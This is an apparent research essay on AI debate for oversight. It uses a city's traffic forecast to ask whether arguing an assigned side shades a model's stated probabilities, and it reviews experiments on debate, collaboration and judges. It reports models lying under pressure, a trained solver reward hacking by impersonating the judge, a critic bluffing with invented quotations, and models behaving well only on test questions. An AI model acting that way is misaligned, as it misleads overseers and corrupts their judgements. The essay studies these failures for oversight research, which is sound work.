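r = p + b + V·W′(r) / (2L)

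Raising L shrinks only the last term. If b is 0.04 and the slope is 0.4 as before, Pro states 0.36 and Con states 0.24 when L = 10. When L = 1,000, Pro states 0.34 and Con states 0.26, and both are being honest, so no accuracy reward can bring their answers back to 0.30.

The city therefore has much more reason to ask debaters before the coin toss, or to ask a non-debating model, if b is large. If b is close to zero, the city loses little by scoring debaters that already know their sides.

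Two copies of a model that read the same evidence and get their sides by coin toss should have the same credence on average. A consistent gap between the probabilities Pro and Con state must come from their roles. Learning from the debate should not produce this gap, because a good argument from Con should lower both debaters' probabilities. But the gap alone can't show whether the roles changed the debaters' beliefs or only the probabilities they report.

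### Tournament debaters with a reason to be accurate

The best evidence comes from human debaters. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Organisers assign sides at random, so debaters learn nothing about a motion from the side they are given. These debaters were also used to arguing for positions they hadn't chosen, presumably unlike the students in Babcock and colleagues' bargaining experiment.

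In each round, the organisers announced a motion, for example that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up. Just before the first speech, they gave the probability of a factual statement that would help one side if true. One statement for the free-movement motion was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. After an hour of debate, they answered a different question related to the same motion. They had also answered factual questions at the start of the tournament, before they knew any of the motions.

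A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the squared error of the probability they stated, so stating their honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning it. The stated probabilities had no effect on who won the debate.

At the start of the tournament, debaters who would argue for a motion and those who would argue against it gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated statements that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely than those arguing against it did. After the debate the gap was 5.1 points, but the fall could be due to chance. The debaters had evidently been listening, since those at the online tournaments could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate effect remained.

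Debaters' politics also affected their stated probabilities, but debating reduced the effect. Beforehand, debaters whose political leanings matched a motion rated helpful statements 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that it shrank because debating kept reinforcing the assigned side, and many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

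The adjudicators at the online tournaments answered the same questions but had no side. Their average answer was 54.6%, while the two sides averaged 51.5% and 60.5%. The midpoint of the two sides' averages is 56.0%, so a council that averaged Pro and Con over many questions would have come close to the adjudicators' average.

### Belief or loyalty

The debaters had no tactical reason to slant their answers, because the answers couldn't affect the verdict. They might still have favored their own side out of habit, or to avoid seeming to concede. A second experiment at the online tournaments helps to test this. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50.

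If debaters were deliberately trading accuracy for the satisfaction of giving a loyal answer, then by the shading formula, raising the prize from €5 to €50 should have cut the gap by 90%, from 7.5 points to less than 1. Instead, the gap was 0.6 points larger with the €50 prize, with a standard error of 3.0. A fall of 6.8 points would be about 2.4 standard errors from that estimate, so deliberate shading fits the data poorly and much of the shift was probably sincere. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes that debaters cared ten times as much about €50 as about €5.

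The experiment is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy has no effect at all, because its margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, which would be most of the gap.

Debaters seem to have persuaded themselves partly by looking for arguments on one side. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. But this imbalance explains only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs.

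More experienced debaters showed less bias. The gap was about 4 points among those with more than the median years of debating, and 10 points among the rest. Debaters may learn to discount their own case with practice, and a model that has argued both sides of thousands of questions might do the same. But less biased people may also stay in debating longer.

If both sides move equally, a gap of 7.2 points makes b about 0.036. That is much smaller than the shading of 0.20 that the formula gives when L = 1, but larger than the 0.02 it gives when L = 10. With a slope of 0.4, the role effect exceeds shading when L is above about 6. The gap is 0.26 standard deviations, much smaller than the gap of up to 0.85 that Murrie and colleagues found between forensic experts on opposite sides.

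### Models betting on themselves

Models that debate also become more confident, though researchers have mostly measured their confidence in winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. There were 60 debates in each of four settings, and the average bets were:

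| Setting | After opening speech | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies, told they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, each sees the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

These are the models' probabilities of winning, not their credences in factual claims. Pro could raise its bet from 73% to 83% during the debate and still give the traffic claim a probability of 0.30. The experiment included no factual claims like that one, so it can't show whether the models' views of the facts also changed.

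It does show that the bets were badly calibrated. Exactly one debater wins each debate, so accurate bets must average 50% across the two sides. The AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, but accurate bets would then average 70% for that side and 30% for the other, which is still 50% overall.

Prasad and Nguyen also report that both debaters were highly confident in 61.7% of debates, but they define this figure inconsistently. They count bets above 75% in the abstract but bets of 75% or more in the introduction. In the results section, they apply the figure to the 60 debates between different models, then give 61.7% again as the share of all 240 debates in which both bets were above 50%. Both of the figures in the results section could be right. The shares of debates with both bets above 75% in the four settings were 61.7%, 35.0%, 33.3% and 0%, which average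 32.5%, matching the paper's figure for all 240 debates.

The paper calls such pairs of bets logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each model placed its last bet before seeing its opponent's final speech, so the two had different information and could occasionally both have good reason for confidence, but that can't explain an average bet of 83.3%.

The experiment also cannot show that taking a side caused the overconfidence. No model estimated who would win without arguing a side, and these models may overestimate the chances of whatever they are asked about. The best evidence that arguing had an effect is the rise in confidence from 50.0% to 57.1% among models that knew the true odds, but even that might have happened because they had just written one more speech than they had read.

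The overconfidence doesn't look much like bluffing, because models bet almost the same amounts whether or not their opponents could see the bets. Telling models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence during the debate to 3.1 points. This resembles the exercise in which bargaining students listed the weaknesses of their own case. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now several generations old, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

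### Statements that depart from belief

A model can also misstate a fact while its belief stays the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models' statements under pressure with their answers when they had no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, and a model counts as having a belief only if its answers are consistent. It counts as lying if it clearly contradicts that belief under pressure.

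Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but weren't more honest.

Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence, because such evidence might change a model's beliefs. Models also acknowledged lying when asked to report on themselves. Both points suggest that the pressure changed the models' statements but not their beliefs. An accuracy score can discourage this kind of misreporting.

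But the neutral answers show what a model believes when it is not under pressure, which may differ from what it believes while arguing a case. It is also harder for a model to persuade itself of a falsehood about the 2020 poverty rate than of an optimistic forecast. These results are from early 2025, and a model's honesty depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so they are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

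Debaters will also argue against their own views when they expect it to help them win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' views on 300 value-laden questions, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise, before any debate. They asked each question five times and then reworded it. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

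The models then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, and chose which side to defend. They frequently abandoned their earlier view to suit the judge. They abandoned it much less often when they were given no description.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had stated beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, it rated the ones against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

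The judge's own opinions might explain both results. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the actual debates and was instructed to be objective. It judged each question 24 times in debates where both sides spoke at the same time, and on average it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time, whoever was defending it. If it shared the debaters' moral views, arguments for those views would win more often even if they were worse. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

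The researchers didn't measure the debaters' views again after the debates, so the experiment can't show whether arguing changed those views. They also describe their method of measuring beliefs as relatively weak, and the questions concern values rather than probabilities.

If sincere belief helps a debater win, verdict rewards could make the problem worse. Training would then favour models that come to believe whichever side they are given, and b would grow. Debaters in the human tournaments got slightly higher marks when their earlier beliefs happened to match their side, which hints that belief does help, though the difference could be due to chance.

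### Models that drop the role

Some models have the opposite problem and stop arguing for their side when the facts are against it. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system for analysing political statements in which one model, the advocate, must read each statement charitably, looking for its valid core or the good intentions behind it. The advocate, which also received a fact-check of each statement, assessed 30 English statements five times each and scored how factually sound each statement was. A separate copy of Mistral Large then labelled each assessment as charitable, balanced or critical.

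The table shows how often the advocate's assessment was actually charitable:

| Advocate's own score for factual soundness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% | 95% |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% | 58% |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no charitable assessments of statements it had scored −1. Mistral Large sometimes did, though less often in German (17%) than in English. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to be critical instead, was critical in 78% of its assessments of statements it scored −1, but in none of its assessments of statements it scored 0 or higher.

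The method itself partly produces this pattern. The advocate itself chose the factual score, so a model already disposed to be harsh would probably give both a low score and a critical assessment. Mistral Large also labelled its own assessments, which might have favoured it in the comparison with Claude.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Dietrich first used a prompt that always put the fact-check ahead of the role, and Claude was charitable only 10% of the time. Its overall rate rose to 39% with a new prompt that told it to look for a valid core despite the fact-check, so some of the apparent failure came from Claude following the first prompt.

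These advocates weren't trying to win anything, and a model trained on verdicts might stick to its position more. Still, the results suggest that a role has little effect on a model's assessment when the facts are clear. The traffic forecast is more like the unverifiable statements, where both models followed the role a little more than half the time. A role, if it can shift a credence at all, is probably more likely to do so on a question like that.

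A debater that drops its role may give the council its honest probability estimate, but it will no longer make the best case for its side.

### Arguments that change a model's answers

Other experiments asked models for their views before and after they argued. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay either for or against Vladimir Putin. Its stated attitude then moved towards the position it had argued, and moved much further when it was given an apparent choice of which essay to write.

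This finding is the closest parallel to self-persuasion in human debaters. It is also a reason to assign sides by coin toss, since letting a debater choose its side might increase the effect. However, the finding concerns an attitude toward a politician rather than a factual probability. If the essay was still in the conversation, the model may also have been keeping its answers consistent with it, without any deeper change.

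Models can move toward the opposing view when an opponent argues back. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. Each model argued for its own view over several rounds, then answered the original question again. GPT-5 switched to the opposing answer in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points from its starting position.

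Human debaters stayed closer to the side they had argued for, even after listening to an hour of opposing arguments. The difference may come from the design, because Geng and colleagues used questions on which models already disagreed. Some of the answers were probably borderline and might have changed even without a debate, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without debating. Because these models started with opposite views, whereas Pro and Con both start at 0.30, the experiment can't show what happens when two models agree and then argue assigned sides.

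Because a model's stated belief may differ from its internal one, Geng and colleagues also asked models to act, for example by deciding a case as a city official. After debates, GPT-5 switched its choice in 40.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40.0%. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. This makes it less likely that the models were only being polite to their opponents, though a model could also keep playing a role when it acts.

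Reading can also change a model's stated views. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of survey questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of a text may matter as well as the facts in it. When models did their own research on the same texts, they collected shorter excerpts and their views usually changed less.

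The city should therefore be careful about what A and B read before they state their sealed probabilities. A long report from a lobby group could shift both models' probabilities before either has a side. After the toss, a debater that collects material only for its own case would fill its context with one-sided text, which could change its belief even if the role alone didn't.

### Roles set by a prompt and roles set by training

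Starting a fresh copy of Pro undoes any change in belief caused by its prompt, but not any caused by its training. It therefore matters whether prompting or training changes a model's beliefs more.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared lighter and deeper ways of giving a model a character. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, including Charles Darwin. To test how firmly the model held a character's beliefs, they had it assert a false claim from the character's time, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. They then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure.

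After light training on 300 answers in character, the model maintained such claims 14% of the time. After deeper training, which taught it the character's worldview and had it describe itself in character, it maintained them 62% of the time. It also relied on them in 70% of its answers to related questions, compared with about 35% after the light training. Truth probe readings changed very little after prompting or light training and somewhat more after the deeper training, although Lampinen and colleagues had seen probe readings reverse during conversations without any training.

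A model that stands by a claim may not believe it, because a model trained well to play a role would do the same. But if deeper training does change belief, long training as an advocate is a greater risk to the city than a prompt that assigns a side.

The risk is greatest when training isn't balanced between the two sides. If a developer trained one model to always support new charges and another to always oppose them, even fresh copies of the two models might disagree about traffic.

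### Separating belief from shading

None of these experiments measured b for a current model making a factual forecast. *The Confident Liar* (2026) describes a useful design in which the prompts for an advocate and a critic are as similar as possible except for the description of the role, so any difference in the results is likely to come from the role. But it measures confidence by the probability the model gives each successive word, which shows how predictable the text is. A model can give a sentence a high probability without believing the claim in it.

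The city could instead train debaters under several different accuracy rewards and compare their stated probabilities. If Pro and Con shade equally, the gap between their numbers is

r_Pro − r_Con = 2b + V·W′ / L

where W′ is Pro's slope. Shading shrinks as L grows, but a change in belief does not. Suppose the average gap is 0.12 among debaters trained with L = 10 and 0.10 among those trained with L = 20. Doubling L halves the shading, so the 0.02 that disappeared was half of it, and shading made up 0.04 of the original gap. The remaining 0.08 is 2b, which makes b 0.04.

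A third group of copies should read the same evidence without taking a side. If Pro and Con average 0.36 and 0.24 but the third group averages 0.20, both debaters are overestimating the traffic claim, which comparing only Pro with Con would not show. The city should also collect probabilities before and after the debate. If the third group reads the transcript and its probabilities move in the same direction as both debaters', all three have probably learned something from the arguments.

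The method assumes that b stays the same as L changes and that training lasts long enough for debaters to find their best numbers. It would also be expensive, because the city would need a separate training run for each value of L. Promising a bigger reward in the prompt would be cheaper, but a model has no particular reason to respond to a reward it never received in training.

Even a good estimate of the average b might not let the city correct Pro's numbers. At the debating tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero for several others. If b varies as much between claims about traffic, air quality and shops, subtracting an average of 0.04 from Pro's numbers would leave some too high and others too low. The city would then need a probability stated before the toss,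 or by a copy that was never given a side.

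## What the contest adds, and what is lost without it

Some ways of getting honest probabilities weaken the contest over the verdict. The most radical one drops the contest and has the two models work together. How much the city should give up to keep rewards zero-sum depends on what the contest contributes, and the experiments published in 2026 provide mixed evidence on that.

### Two models that try to agree

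Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the contest is itself the obstacle, because it rewards models for persuading the judge whether or not they are right. Their alternative borrows from human mediation:

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question independently. If their answers differ, they go on.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every specific conflict and decides who has the better argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
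3. Each updates its belief, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 up to five times, and stop as soon as they agree.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads both final positions and gives an answer.

In the standard debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B acted as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

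| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge reads independent advice from both | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Standard debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. But taking the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better than either method.

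That last comparison is a little unfair, since a judge may not know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model started out right about half the time. In that version, disagreement resolution averaged 59% across the 12 combinations and debate averaged 42%, so the results of the discussion don't come only from deferring to the stronger model.

The judge, however, almost never changed the outcome. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The 62.1% is therefore roughly how often the two models agreed on the right answer. In most of the other cases, they agreed on the wrong one and the judge accepted it.

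### The theorem and its calibrated models

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theorem: if the judge is weak enough and both models are reasonably calibrated, disagreement resolution beats debate. A debate always ends with two rival answers, and a very weak judge picks between them almost at random. Collaboration therefore wins if the models jointly reach the right answer more than half the time. To show that they do, the proof scores each model by

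β = average of (Z − p)²

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and Z is 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The proof concludes that each model is wrong at most 4β of the time, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time.

I think the proof has a gap. A model that is certain of the wrong answer has p = 0 and Z = 0, so its β is a perfect 0 even though it is always wrong. The argument works if β is the average of (1 − p)², which compares the model's probability with the truth rather than with its own choice. Two models that each give the right answer a probability of 0.90 are then both right at least 92% of the time. At 0.75, that minimum drops to 50%.

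The repaired condition requires much more than calibration. A model that gives 0.50 to each of two answers, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated, but the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The theorem requires two models that end up confident of the truth.

The models in the experiment were often confident in wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 0.75, medium as 0.50 and low as 0.25, then measured the squared error. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.068 when it switched to the right answer and 0.549 when it switched to the wrong one. To get those averages, it must have reported high confidence at least 95% of the time in both cases. A judge who saw the word "high" would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right, though the judge's instructions list only answers and reasoning, not confidence.

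### What collaboration takes for granted

One model always began with the right answer, so the other could always adopt it. But Pro and Con might both have overlooked the same traffic study, in which case neither would bring it up, however willing they were to cooperate.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and accept that a dishonest model would undermine either method. They used prompting alone, without training either model. In the congestion charge example, two collaborating models would have no verdict to win and so no reason to shade their estimates. They would both state 0.30, agree at once and stop, since nothing would reward either of them for looking further.

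Training could make this worse. The judge accepted 605 of 607 joint answers, so if a developer rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, the models could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing on anything. This is an inference from the acceptance rate, since nobody has run that training, but Kovařík warned about this kind of shared reward.

Pressure to agree can also spread mistakes among copies of one model. In Carro and colleagues' study of human and AI judges, panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges read a debate and then discussed it. Each judge was instructed to start from a true or a false general belief. When the judges had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, correct judges in the minority gave in more often (25.8%) than incorrect ones (17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

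### Training against an opponent

The best evidence for adversarial rewards comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a judge model's approval as the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

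They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a solver called Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, a critic called Bob responds to the solution before the judge decides. The same model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is the remaining share, so their rewards add up to 1.

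Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. Training on the true answers, an approximate ceiling, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is small, but the two versions differed much more after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, she had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training, so this stability probably matters more than the two points.

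The contest needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced, but also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Bob began to bluff when the judge was weakened by having its reasoning removed and its response capped at fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed she had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

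The usual prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm solutions that were correct. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved just as he did under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice. Training also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to a similar peak. A line in Pro's prompt asking for its honest credence would presumably lose its effect in the same way if shading that credence helped Pro win.

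Bob could also judge Alice's solutions better than his critiques showed. In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward him for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. This favours collecting a debater's estimate separately, with its own reward, over relying on the argument to convey it.

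The experiment shows what a trained opponent adds compared with no opponent. It doesn't show that the rewards must sum to exactly 1, because no run kept Bob and let the total vary by a known amount. Preliminary runs that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not train alongside Alice, did no better than the baseline. But a draw worth half a win to each side would keep the total constant, so those runs don't show whether a constant total is necessary. A judge may also find it harder to catch a persuasive falsehood about traffic than one about mathematics, which has definite answers.

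### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues come closer to separating the critic from the contest, because their critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. In their baseline, a proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. They measured how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones using macro-F1, which averages its performance on the two kinds and reaches 100 when the judge makes no mistakes.

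| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The third gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and the last two could be due to chance. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

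Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

So a judge can gain a good deal from an independent check when no model gains from another's loss. But nobody trained these models on the results. Kenton and colleagues' Bob also conceded readily at first, and only training showed how he would behave once his reward depended on it. A critic that shares in the proposer's success might learn to agree too often, and a test without training can't reveal that.

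The judge's strength probably explains much of the conflict with Jiang and colleagues' results. In their experiment, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by about three points with stronger judges. A contest helps a judge who can check the arguments, but otherwise it is better for the models to resolve their disagreement first. The city's councillors are presumably somewhere in between, able to look up a traffic count but not to audit a forecasting model.

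### Judges who already have an opinion

Councillors will also arrive with views about drivers and clean air. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct in about half the cases.

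Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Mainstream judges benefited most from having two sides. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

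The judges' confidence was much less impressive. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, where lower is better. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would get 0.25. Even after debate, then, these judges' probabilities were only slightly more useful than having no opinion, so a good estimate from another source could help a lot.

Carro and colleagues found human confidence more informative. People who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of their judgements overall, and in 74.0% of the judgements they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. As in Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser didn't help.

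AI judges were harder to move from the beliefs their prompts gave them. Claude Sonnet 4 judges who began with a false general belief went from 13.1% to 8.1% correct after debate, while those who began with a true one went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges who began with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5%, ahead of the human judges. The difference may be that debaters in that experiment had reference sources to cite, so they could give the judge evidence it lacked. A council that hasn't read the records from other cities is in a similar position to that judge.

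### A judge who also sees the debaters' probabilities

No published experiment seems to have given a judge two opposing debaters' probabilities for the same factual claim and measured whether the judge did better. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters did state probabilities, but these were their chances of winning the debate, not the chances that a claim was true. Theoretical work has gone further. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, a debater can challenge its opponent's stated probability, and a verifier settles the dispute using random samples of the disputed step. A council forecasting next year's traffic couldn't use this check, because it can't sample traffic that hasn't happened yet.

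Cooperative systems routinely share confidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) lists several methods that show each model's confidence to the other models or to whatever combines their answers. In Lin and Hooi's experiments, part of the gain came from how the system picked its final answer. It took the more confident model's answer when it had confidence scores and broke ties at random when it didn't. But the models' own answers also improved. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-70B finished at 75.1% when the models shared corrected confidence and 69.3% when they didn't. Models can evidently use each other's confidence scores when neither gains by exaggerating. Zhu and colleagues warn that models may also ignore or misuse accurate scores, so they trained theirs to read confidence as well as state it.

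A judge in a contest faces two further problems. The first is that it may penalize honest doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the AI judges it tested were biased against answers containing phrases such as "I am unsure", even though the phrases didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Those judges are now old, and the experiment expressed uncertainty in words, not numbers. If current judges react similarly to a stated 0.60, a debater would gain by stating 0.95 instead, and the slope in the shading formula would be steep.

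The other problem is that a judge can copy a number more easily than it can check an argument. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had given an opinion, and Jiang and colleagues' judge accepted almost anything that two models agreed on. A judge like that will adopt any mistake the debaters share. In Stan and Napoletano (2026), *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, panels of three different models were wrong 18% of the time when they were unanimous.

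Stan and Napoletano's own method disregards stated confidence, so a model gains nothing by inflating it. The method estimates each model's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers, then weights the model's support for an answer accordingly. A model that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support counts against the answer it backs. The city could likewise use old forecasts to learn how far to trust each debater's numbers. However, Stan and Napoletano point out that the method fails when a model behaves well on the test questions and badly afterwards. A debater that is careful only about checkable claims would behave this way.

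The missing experiment would use forecasts whose outcomes the researchers know but the models don't. Two copies of a model would debate each one, with sides assigned by coin toss, and different judges would see different things:

| What the judge sees | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Arguments only | The baseline |
| Arguments and probabilities stated by debaters who know their sides | Whether shaded numbers help or mislead |
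| Arguments and probabilities sealed before the toss | What honest numbers add |
| Arguments and a non-debating copy's probability | Whether the debaters' own numbers are needed |
| Sealed probabilities only | What the arguments add to the numbers |

Each judge would give a verdict and a probability, and the researchers would score the probability after revealing the outcome. The last row matters most for judging the contest's value. If judges who see only the sealed numbers forecast as well as those who also read the debate, the debate isn't improving the estimate, though it may have other uses.

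The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the numbers reduced a judge's average squared error from 0.23 to 0.21, and individual squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. With separate groups of judges, researchers would need about 2,450 judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, Rahman and colleagues collected 448 judgements of debates. It would be cheaper to have the same AI judges assess every forecast under all five conditions, but the results might not apply to people.

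Researchers should also run it before and after training the debaters to win, since Bob's early concessions predicted his later behaviour poorly. They should include some forecasts for which they hide a decisive study from the models until the sealed probabilities are in, then give it to one debater. On those forecasts the sealed probabilities are wrong and only the arguments can correct them, so any harm from judges deferring to the probabilities would show up there first.
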